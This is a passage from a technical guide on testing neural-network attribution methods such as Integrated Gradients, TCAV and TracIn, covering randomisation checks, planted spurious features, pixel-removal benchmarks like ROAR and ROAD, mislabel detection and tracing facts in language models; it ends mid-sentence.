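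Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) observe in *f-INE* that an example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. They therefore redefine influence as a hypothesis test, in which an example counts as influential if its effect stands out from the randomness of training. Their algorithm needs only one run. They report that it reliably found planted examples that shifted the opinions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Planted examples probably have stronger effects than ordinary ones, so finding them is easier than explaining a typical prediction.

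A Captum user who can train the model a few times can look for examples that appear near the top of the list each time. With 50,000 training photographs, two unrelated lists of 100 would share 0.2 photographs on average. An overlap of ten is therefore far more than chance would produce, even though 90% of each list differs between the runs.

TracIn's results should also change when the network loses what it learned, but the last-layer version, `TracInCPFast`, can still give plausible results for an untrained network. If such a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, the product of the errors, g · g′, is 0.90 for two examples with the same label and −0.10 for two with different labels. If the last hidden layer follows a ReLU, no activation is negative, so every proponent of a zebra photograph has the label "zebra" and every opponent has another label. `TracInCPFast` would therefore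 return a convincing list of zebras for a network that has not been trained on any. To learn anything from the trained network's list, a user should compare the particular zebras in it with those in the list from random weights.

### What a pass rules out

A clear failure can be enough to reject a method for a task. If the scores stay the same when the network's behaviour changes completely, they can't explain that behaviour. A pass shows only that the scores depend on the network in some way.

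*GeoXplain* (2026) applies the weight test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, using three cases and five random seeds. The attributions fell to almost nothing once the randomisation reached the model's input layers. The paper treats passing this test as necessary for trustworthy attributions but not as proof that they are scientifically valid. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be useless for the task.

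Passing this test is weak evidence that the maps are correct. Suppose the signs in every Integrated Gradients map were reversed, so that each pixel that raised the zebra logit appeared to have lowered it. The rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps would stay the same, because both maps would have changed in the same way. Moving every score to a different pixel, using the same rearrangement in every map, wouldn't affect the correlation either. The altered maps would be wrong about nearly everything, but they would pass whenever the original maps do.

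Stability has the same limitation. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, the TCAV score was reliably 0 for a concept that had no effect on the logit.

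## Tests with a planted answer

Randomisation tests can't show whether a method scores the right pixel, concept or training example highly, because nobody knows which one is right. Researchers can instead plant the answer. For example, they might add a watermark to every zebra image in the training data and to no other animal's images, train a network, and check that it relies on the watermark. A good explanation of "zebra" should then point to the watermark.

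The check matters because networks sometimes ignore a planted cue. If a network still recognises zebras by their stripes, a map that highlights the stripes is correct, but a researcher who assumed the network used the watermark would mark it wrong. One way to check is to add the watermark to pictures of horses and count how many the network now calls zebras. A network that responds to the watermark may still use the stripes as well.

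### Three kinds of attribution and a hospital tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions to features, concepts and training examples reveal a spurious feature. A spurious feature is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task.

The networks had three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays (12,282 training images in five age groups), grading arthritis from knee X-rays (5,778 training images in five grades), and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each experiment, the researchers added one spurious feature to one class of the training data. The feature was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, they added it to the images of children who had not reached puberty.

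They checked each network by adding the feature to images that it had not assigned to the marked class. If more than 85% of these images switched to that class, they called the network a spurious model. For a normal model, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every class and all three features. They trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds.

The methods were as follows.

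- For **features**, they used Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.
- For **concepts**, they used TCAV with 100 CAVs per concept. On the hands, they tested the spurious features and six anatomical regions, such as the wrist, with 325 images for each concept.
- For **training examples**, they used influence functions, not TracIn. They calculated these for a simpler linear model that imitated the network, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

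The study's evidence about TracIn is therefore indirect. Across 150 test images, TracIn's ranking of the training examples had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with the ranking from influence functions. This is fairly high, but the two rankings could still differ in their top examples.

Three measures compare the explanations. The first tests whether an explanation detects a known feature, by comparing a spurious model's explanation of a tagged image with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The second, "cause for concern", compares the spurious and normal models' explanations of images without the tag. If these look alike, a user who sees only untagged images has no reason to suspect the spurious model. The third, the false-alarm measure, compares the two models' explanations of tagged images. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one for the spurious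 model. If the similarity is high, the explanation may highlight the tag even when the model doesn't use it.

For pixel maps, the researchers measured similarity with SSIM. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. Integrated Gradients had these results:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: spurious model and ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
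| Tagged image: normal model and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Tagged image: spurious and normal model | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Untagged image: spurious and normal model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blurred image: spurious model and ideal map | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The second row makes the first less encouraging. On the dogs, Integrated Gradients highlighted the tag almost as clearly for a network that ignored it as for one that depended on it. The plain gradient did even worse on the dogs, scoring 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one. A user who saw the tag highlighted in such a map would learn very little about the network. On the hands, the gap was wider and the map was somewhat informative.

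Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity to the ideal map on all three tasks, and usually the most false alarms too. It had already tended to trace edges regardless of the network's weights, and a method that outlines the tag whether or not the network relies on it will score well when the tag is the right answer.

All four methods did badly with the blurred background. The black baseline may partly explain Integrated Gradients' poor result, because the background of an X-ray is mostly dark and pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution. It can't be the whole reason, since the plain gradient uses no baseline and reached only 0.21 on the hands. But another table in the paper lists 0.70 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for Integrated Gradients in what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

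TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also gave fewer false positives, because it found no reliance on the planted features in the normal models. TCAV was the most dependable method in this study for detecting a tag the user already suspects.

In the training-example lists, too, more of the top-ranked images for a tagged test image had tags if the model was spurious. The "identical class metric", a common way of judging such lists, would have missed the problem. It measures the share of top-ranked training images that have the same label as the test image, and people often take a high share as a good sign. The share went up in the spurious models, which makes sense because the tag marked a single class, so a list full of tagged images is also full of images with the same label.

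### When nobody suspects the tag

Adebayo and colleagues focused mainly on a user who receives a trained network and doesn't know that the tag matters. They conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals the problem in that case. For feature attribution, part of the difficulty is logical, and even a perfect method would not remove it.

Suppose a normal model's logit for the marked class is b, the evidence from the bones. A spurious model's logit is b + 5t, where t is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it isn't. If the image and the baseline are both untagged, t is 0 along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives both models identical scores. These scores are correct for both models, but they don't show that the spurious model relies on the tag when it is present.

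With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, Captum would return 5 for t in this example, which would reveal the tag. But a real tag is a pattern of many pixels, and a tiny change to one pixel in an empty corner is not much like adding a tag. The plain gradient also shows how the output would respond to hypothetical changes, and it did not solve the problem in the study.

TCAV has a similar limit because it tests only the concepts that the user supplies. The researchers compared TCAV scores for anatomical concepts between spurious and normal models and found no significant difference. The test used so few concepts that it could have missed a modest difference, but a user who tested only the wrist and finger joints would have little reason to suspect a hospital tag.

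An algorithm such as ACE could propose the concepts instead. ACE cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and runs TCAV on the groups. In a trial by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The lists of training examples have an advantage because they include images from the contaminated data. If every training image of one class has a tag, any list made up mostly of that class will show tags. But ten images drawn at random from the class would show them too, so the user might do just as well by browsing the training data.

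The untagged-image result for feature attribution is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. An SSIM of 0.35 means that the maps from spurious and normal models differed. Comparing the maps of two normal models trained from different seeds would help show whether that difference is larger than the normal variation between training runs. A user would also have to recognise the difference without the normal model's map for comparison.

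*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to evaluate this and compare all types of explanation. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical test could separate the explanations of two groups of networks even if a person couldn't tell from them that something is wrong, or what it is.

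Adebayo and colleagues put the question to people directly. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious features and left the other group unwarned. Each participant rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

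| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores tended to reject the spurious model. This is what one would expect, since someone who is looking for a tag and sees a high score for "tag" has little to interpret.

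The researchers conclude that no method was effective without the warning, which is fair if "effective" means that people reject the network. But unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model 3 and the normal model 4, while those who saw no explanation rated both 4. The explanations may therefore have made people slightly more cautious about the spurious model, though not cautious enough to stop its deployment. Influence functions didn't help people tell the two models apart with or without the warning. The study with participants didn't include Integrated Gradients or TracIn, so it provides only indirect evidence about them, through related methods.

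These methods are most useful when a Captum user already suspects a specific tag. To check it with Integrated Gradients, the user should explain images that contain the tag, set the target to the class the tag marks, and ideally compare the attribution map with one from a network that doesn't use the tag. With TCAV, the user should test the tag as a concept against the same class. With TracIn, the user should choose a test image that contains the tag.

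### Captions and pasted dogs

Two earlier experiments tested TCAV by varying how much a network relies on the planted cue. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn the classes from the pictures, the captions or both. They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. At 30% noise, each correct caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word.

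The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned. If its accuracy remained high, it could classify the pictures without captions. They then trained one CAV on pictures of the class and another on captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and TCAV gave the picture concept a high score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose too. People who looked at pixel maps from the same kind of network identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

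The match between TCAV and accuracy is good evidence, but the known answer is only approximate. High accuracy on cab images without captions shows that the network doesn't need a caption, but it might still use one when it is there. The reported results also cover only two classes and four networks.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) used a larger set-up called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

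Both networks were trained on the same images, so any difference in what they rely on comes from the labels. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance, but raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. The objects mattered far more to the object network, so a good attribution method should give them higher scores for that network.

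BAM covers TCAV, Integrated Gradients and several other pixel methods, but no method that attributes predictions to training examples. TCAV showed the largest difference between the two networks, followed closely by GradCAM, which scores image regions using gradients at the last convolutional layer.

The size of the difference is a poor basis for ranking TCAV above pixel methods, because the scores have different scales. A TCAV score can move from 0 to 1 when many small sensitivities change sign, while the average brightness of a region in a pixel map usually changes less. Another part of BAM avoids this problem. Yang and Kim pasted dogs into the images of one scene class, then two, and so on up to ten. The more classes contain dogs, the less a dog helps identify the scene. When only the bamboo forest images had dogs, removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When all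 ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%.

The researchers correlated these drops in accuracy with the change in each method's score for the dog. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, and TCAV still came first, with GradCAM close behind. The other methods' scores changed much less as the dog became less useful. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, co-wrote this benchmark, but the result doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a map looks right.

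The dog CAV may not represent dogs specifically. It came from 100 scenes with a pasted dog and 100 scenes with nothing pasted, so the linear classifier could separate them by detecting any pasted object, or the sharp edges left by the cutting. This would hardly affect the scores in this benchmark, because dogs are the only objects in the second experiment. To learn about dogs in particular, a user would need contrasting scenes with other pasted objects.

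BAM's remaining tests apply only to pixel methods. In one, a method applied to the scene network should score a pasted object lower than the scenery it covers, because the object is less useful for naming the scene. The plain gradient and GradCAM did best. The other test adds a dog-like patch that the researchers have adjusted until the network's logits hardly change. Most methods, including Integrated Gradients, scored the region clearly higher with the patch than without it. Yang and Kim take this as a reason to doubt multiplying gradients by the image.

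The benchmark provides only limited evidence against Integrated Gradients because it uses only the positive scores in each map. Suppose two pixels in the original region score 1 and −1, and the patch changes these scores to 3 and −3. The scores sum to zero in both cases, which agrees with the unchanged logit. If we discard the negative scores, the region's importance seems to triple. A patch adjusted to keep the output unchanged could easily contain effects that cancel like this. The result is a good reason for caution when plotting only the positive scores, but it less clearly shows a fault in the signed scores.

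### Concepts with an exact definition

Even in BAM, we know only whether a dog should matter more or less to the scene network than in another case, not how much it should matter. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Explainability* that the true relationship between a concept and a class is hard to establish with real photographs, so they built a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image contains several simple objects, and the researchers control properties such as colour, shape, texture and position. A class such as "striped triangles" has an exact definition, so an accurate network has to use stripes and triangles.

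They used it to study three ways in which TCAV scores can mislead.

**Results can differ between layers.** In a network trained on Elements, linear classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. But for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The influence should be negative, because a cross is not a square. A user who chose the earlier layer would have drawn the wrong conclusion even though the classifier was accurate.

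Nicolson and colleagues say this happens because a direction in one layer usually has no exact counterpart in another. Two CAVs are equivalent only if adding the first to the earlier layer's activation changes the later layer's activation by the second for every image. A ReLU is enough to prevent this, because lowering a unit's input by 1 can change its output from 2 to 1 in one image but only from 0.5 to 0 in another. The paper proves that, for smooth functions, exact equivalence requires the mapping from one layer to the next to be linear, apart from a component that repeats with the CAV as its period. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

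To measure how often this matters, they count how many layers have significant scores above the average score for random CAVs and how many have significant scores below it. Their consistency score is 1 if all these layers are on the same side, 0 if they split evenly, and 0.5 if they split three to one.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Cases that divide evenly | 5.5% | 2.1% |
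| Cases at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |

The ImageNet figures come from six classes and 16 concepts. Results from different layers agree most of the time, but a result from a single layer can mislead. For the classes "tiger" and "leopard", only a late layer showed a positive influence of stripes, while results from earlier layers suggested that the network was not sensitive to stripes at all.

**Concepts can become entangled.** The researchers made three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour and shape was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles also came in other colours. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it was almost as high as the similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

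For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores only to stripes and triangles in the first version. In the second, "red" also scored highly, although colour isn't part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably didn't depend on red.

That evidence isn't quite conclusive, because anything red in the second version is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for triangles and still make no mistakes. In that case, the high TCAV score would be right. One could test this by recolouring a red striped triangle and checking whether the logit changes. If it doesn't, the score comes from the overlap between the two CAVs.

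CAVs for concepts that can't occur together tend to point in partly opposite directions. A CAV for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green", and a high score for red could simply mean that blue counts against the class.

**A CAV can encode position.** Because Captum flattens each activation, a classifier can give different weights to the same feature in different parts of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with stripes only on the left, the weights were concentrated on the left and nearly zero elsewhere, so those CAVs barely test for stripes on the right.

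They turned this into a planted test with the class "striped triangles on the left". TCAV gave high scores to stripes on the left and to triangles on the left. The scores for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from those for random CAVs. This is the correct answer, and it shows TCAV can detect a fairly subtle fact about a network if the example pictures are well chosen.

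A Captum user can check a CAV for this kind of bias. For the GoogLeNet layer `inception4c`, the CAV's weights form a 14 by 14 grid, and the L2 norm of the weights at each position measures how much the CAV depends on that position. If the striped pictures are mostly close-ups with the stripes in the middle, that bias will probably be visible in the grid.

The researchers also tried their advice on a network that detects melanoma. Classifiers trained to tell clinical concepts from random skin images were only 50% to 65% accurate, which is close to guessing. Contrasting each concept with images that experts had labelled as lacking it raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. Classifiers for distractions, such as a ruler in the photograph, reached 80% to 90%. On real images, TCAV may therefore be worst at representing the concepts that matter most to a doctor.

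### Finding wrong labels

To test methods that attribute predictions to training examples, researchers often mislabel some of the training data on purpose and then rank all of it by self-influence. A good method should put the mislabelled examples near the top.

Pruthi and colleagues first trained a network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. They then mislabeled 10% of the 50,000 training images, giving each the wrong label to which the first network assigned the highest probability. A second network, trained on the altered set, reached 87.0% accuracy on the test images, compared with 93.4% for the first.

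TracIn, using only the last layer, placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of the list. A person who checked those 10,000 images would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors. A random order would put about 1,000 errors in the first 10,000 images, and a perfect order would put all 5,000 first. Influence functions placed less than half of the errors in the first 20%, as did representer points, a method that divides a logit among the training examples. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

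This comparison puts influence functions at a disadvantage because they were computed using only the last layer's final parameters. On handwritten digits, where the network was small enough to use all the parameters, TracIn again found more of the errors than influence functions did. It found slightly more when it used every training step instead of checkpoints.

Captum's CIFAR-10 tutorial repeats the experiment on a smaller network, again with 10% of the labels altered. It trains the network for 101 epochs, saves six checkpoints and calculates self-influence with `TracInCPFast`, which took half a minute for all 50,000 images. The loading function returns 1 as the weight for every checkpoint. Equal weights don't change the ranking here because the learning rate was constant.

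The tutorial plots a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of mislabelled images found against the share of correctly labelled images that a person would have to check to find them. According to the tutorial, mislabelled images tend to come first, and a better network should improve the result. It doesn't give the area under the curve. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 result from Pruthi and colleagues corresponds to finding at least 80% of the mislabelled images while checking at most 13% of the correctly labelled ones.

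What neither recovery curve shows is whether TracIn does better than simply ranking the images by their loss. A mislabelled image also tends to have a high loss, and the two rankings should be similar, as the formula for last-layer self-influence shows. At one checkpoint, it is the learning rate times the squared length of the activation times the squared length of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. If p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label, then

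‖g‖² = (1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the other classes

With two classes, ‖g‖² equals 2(1 − p)², which increases with the loss, −log p. If all activations also had the same length, ranking examples by self-influence at one checkpoint would give the same order as ranking them by loss. With ten classes, ‖g‖² lies between 1.11 and 2 times (1 − p)², so the rankings can differ, but not by much.

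The small difference may favour self-influence. Suppose the network gives one image's label a probability of 5% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. It gives a second image's label 20% and a single other class 80%. The first image has the higher loss (3.0 compared with 1.6), but the second has the higher ‖g‖² (1.28 compared with 1.00). The second looks more like a wrong label because the network is confident in one particular other class, while the first looks more like a confusing picture.

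The checkpoints probably matter more than the choice between the two quantities. The CIFAR-10 network from Pruthi and colleagues ended with 99.6% accuracy on its altered training labels, so it had memorised nearly all the errors. Its final loss would be a poor guide to them, but many would still have a high loss midway through training. A fair comparison with TracIn would therefore average the loss over the same checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues mention that there may be ways to find wrong labels without influence. Someone cleaning a dataset can calculate both rankings, since each takes only a forward pass per image and checkpoint when TracIn uses the last layer. Without that comparison, success at finding wrong labels is good evidence that TracIn's ranking is useful, but much weaker evidence that it measures influence correctly.

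Self-influence also involves only one example at a time, so a method could be excellent at detecting badly fitted images and still return the wrong proponents for a zebra photograph. Testing the choice of proponents requires a known link between a particular prediction and particular training examples.

### Tracing facts to the texts that state them

Language models offer such a link. If a model completes a sentence with a fact, and only certain training texts state that fact, an attribution method should presumably rank those texts near the top. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) compares three ways of finding them: TracIn, the similarity of the model's internal representations, and BM25. BM25 is an ordinary text-search formula that doesn't use the model. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

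BM25 scored highest without any tuning, despite extensive efforts to optimise the other two. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 points if the first relevant text is at the top of the list, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and so on. BM25 scored 77.55 and the best attribution method scored 67.66. A baseline that simply ranks training texts with the same answer first scored 14.50, so the attribution methods did much more than match answers.

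The comparison already used an improved TracIn. According to *FASTTRACK* (2024), which follows the same set-up, this version rescales each gradient using the optimiser's record of past gradient sizes and then sets the gradient's length to 1. Captum's TracIn classes do neither, so their results may differ. *FASTTRACK* also leaves TracIn out of its test on a second dataset, because gradient comparison, unlike BM25, is meaningful only when the query and the training texts have the same question-and-answer form.

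More recent results show that TracIn's performance depends heavily on how its score is computed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests many variants on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary TracIn averaged 0.05, and using the cosine between gradients instead of the dot product raised this to 0.15. A version that treats the layers separately averaged 0.04 with the original scoring rule, but 0.99 with a rule based on negative log-odds, slightly ahead of BM25 at 0.96.

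Gradients can therefore contain the information even when the standard TracIn score does not reflect it. A researcher who tries many variants will tend to find one that suits the benchmark, so the 0.99 needs to be confirmed on other data. Captum uses the plain dot product, so the result for standard TracIn is more relevant to it.

This test measures how well a method finds texts that state a fact, which may not be the texts that changed the model's prediction. BM25's higher score therefore doesn't show that it explains language models better than TracIn. A model could learn where someone was born from a text that states it, or piece it together from several that don't. If a fact appears in 1,000 training texts, any one of them may have had almost no effect. BM25 would rank all of them highly, even for a model that had never seen them. It is the better tool for finding a source to check a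 claim against, but a high score on this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what influenced the model.

### How planted signals differ from natural ones

Yang and Kim point out that success on their pasted images doesn't guarantee correct attributions on real ones. They argue that failure is more informative, since a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one too. This argument works only if the planted signal is easier to find than a real one, which may not always be true.

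A planted cue is easier to detect than a natural one in several ways. The tag in the study by Adebayo and colleagues was visible, stayed in one place and marked a single class, and the spurious models relied on it heavily. The thresholds excluded every network that scored between 10% and 85%, and a network trained on a natural cue that is only partly reliable might well score in that range. Planting also makes it easy to produce examples for TCAV, because one can stamp a tag on any image and keep an identical copy without it. A user who suspects that a model relies on dry grass in zebra photographs has no such pairs, and pictures of dry grass differ from other pictures in many other ways.

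Natural cues can also lack a clear location. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the contrast and noise of the whole image, which makes it more like their blurred background, where the methods did worst, than like their tag.

Other natural cues may be easier to find. A radiologist knows which marks hospitals put on X-rays and might test for them without being warned, but participants judging a dog classifier had no reason to expect a hospital tag. A background that fills half the picture is also easier to notice in a pixel map than a small label in the corner.

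Planted wrong labels could be easier or harder to find than real ones. Pruthi and colleagues chose plausible errors, such as the label "horse" for a picture that the network scored as slightly horse-like, and these are probably harder to spot than random ones. But they spread the errors over all kinds of images, including clear ones. Human labellers make more of their mistakes on blurred or ambiguous pictures, where even a correct label can have a high loss, so a ranking by self-influence would mix the real errors with difficult pictures that are correctly labelled.

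## Tests that remove what was scored as important

With a planted cue, researchers know the right answer, but only for a network trained on altered data. A removal test works on an ordinary network. The researcher removes the items a method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is good, this should change the prediction more than removing the same number of items at random.

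Removal means something different for each method. For Integrated Gradients, it means replacing pixels with other values, because an image can't have missing pixels. For TCAV, removing a concept such as a zebra's stripes requires deciding what the coat looks like instead. For TracIn, a training image can be left out, but the network then has to be retrained.

### Deleting pixels

The deletion curve is the test of pixel scores that needs the least computation. The researcher replaces the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in every test picture with a fixed colour, measures the network's accuracy, and repeats this for larger shares. A steep fall in accuracy is supposed to mean that the scores were good.

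However, the network was not trained on photographs with greyed-out pixels, and it may fail on them whichever pixels are missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels replaced, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and most of the fall came from the unfamiliar pictures.

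Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore removes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test pictures and trains new networks from scratch. They applied it to 18 scoring methods and three photograph collections, training five networks on each altered dataset. They trained 2,700 networks in total, including those for a variant that keeps the highest-scoring pixels instead.

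The table shows accuracy after removing the 90% of pixels ranked most important. Lower accuracy means that the removed pixels contained more of the information the new networks needed.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
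| Integrated Gradients, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 14.93% | 27.81% | 29.41% |

Integrated Gradients did worse than random on all three datasets, both at this level of removal and when any smaller share of pixels was removed. Guided backpropagation also did worse than random, and so did the plain gradient at this level of removal.

The variant that keeps pixels suggests one reason. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top tenth of pixels by Integrated Gradients reached 62.64% accuracy, but those trained on the bottom tenth reached 60.30%, and both far exceeded the 37.24% for a random tenth. The same happened on the other two datasets. ROAR ranked the signed scores, so the bottom of the list holds the pixels with the most negative scores, and these may well lie on the bird too. Ranking by the squared score puts large positive and large negative scores at the top, and Hooker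 and colleagues found that squaring alone made Integrated Gradients slightly better than random. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating negative scores as unimportant. It is weaker evidence against ranking pixels by the size of their scores, although doing so was still only slightly better than random.

### What retraining changes

ROAR tests new networks, not the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may carry the same information.

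They defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features. Four features contain a weak signal that determines the label, and all 16 share much stronger noise. A deliberately bad ranking lists the 12 features without signal as the most important. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy falls quickly as those features are removed, so the ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy holds up until the features with signal begin to be removed.

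This example is less favourable to ROAR than it seems. The 12 features carry the shared noise, so a linear model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four, just as the stripe classifier earlier used brightness. Removing them does break that model. The deletion curve fairly measured which features the model used, and ROAR which features any such model would need. Integrated Gradients describes one network, so only the deletion curve is the right kind of test, but it can't separate the network's reliance on a pixel from its reaction to the grey patch left in its place.

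### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the retrained network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose the class depends on whether an object is on the left or right of the picture. A good attribution method scores the object's pixels as important, so the researcher replaces them with grey. The retrained network can then predict the class from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good method scores poorly on ROAR.

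Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered picture is known. If the removed pixels are all filled with the same colour, anyone can recover the mask from the altered picture, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

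The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A random mask contains no information about the class, so leakage could be another reason why Integrated Gradients did worse than random in ROAR.

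Rong and colleagues fill each hole with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to recover. This also made the results more consistent. A method that ranks pixels well should score well whether researchers remove the top pixels first or the bottom ones first. The rankings of eight attribution methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling. When the top pixels were removed first, the correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. They therefore drop the retraining and call the test ROAD ("remove and debias"). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

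With the new filling, simple averaging over noisy copies moved from last place to first among four versions of Integrated Gradients, and the ordinary method moved from first to second. The squared version, which had been far ahead in the original ROAR experiments, came third. A ranking of attribution methods can therefore depend on how the removed pixels are filled in. Rong and colleagues didn't compare these methods with a random ranking, so their results don't overturn ROAR's main finding.

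ROAD also has a weakness. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running ROAR and ROAD. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about it. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is that removing pixels according to blurred maps takes out solid patches, which are harder to fill in from their surroundings than scattered dots. Song and colleagues show how much the shape matters by removing 90% of the pixels from bird photographs without using a network to choose them. Retrained accuracy was 61.95% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5.33% when they formed one random rectangle. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* suggests a similar effect in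 its 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps made it score as well as the best method. In the same experiments, accuracy didn't fall until the test had removed 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) concludes that satisfying completeness and sensitivity doesn't guarantee a good ranking of pixels. This is correct because completeness only requires the scores to sum to the change in output when every pixel returns to the baseline together. It doesn't constrain the change when only the top tenth return. In ROAR, scoring and removal differed even more, because the scores used a black baseline but removed pixels were replaced with the average colour. A black pixel then scores zero even if turning it grey would change the prediction.

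Someone checking a single map should therefore remove whole regions, such as the zebra's flank, and try more than one way of filling them in. If removing a region lowers the logit much more than removing other regions of the same size and shape, the network probably depends on something there.

### Integrated Gradients inside a language model

Removal is easier to define inside a language model, because the replacement can be an activation that the model produces for another prompt. Researchers use such replacements to find circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task.

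A standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher writes a counterfactual prompt, such as one with different names, and runs the model on both prompts. Activation patching then replaces one component's activation in the original run with its activation from the counterfactual run. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, the component matters. Testing every connection this way is too slow for a large model because each connection needs its own run.

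Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score of a component as

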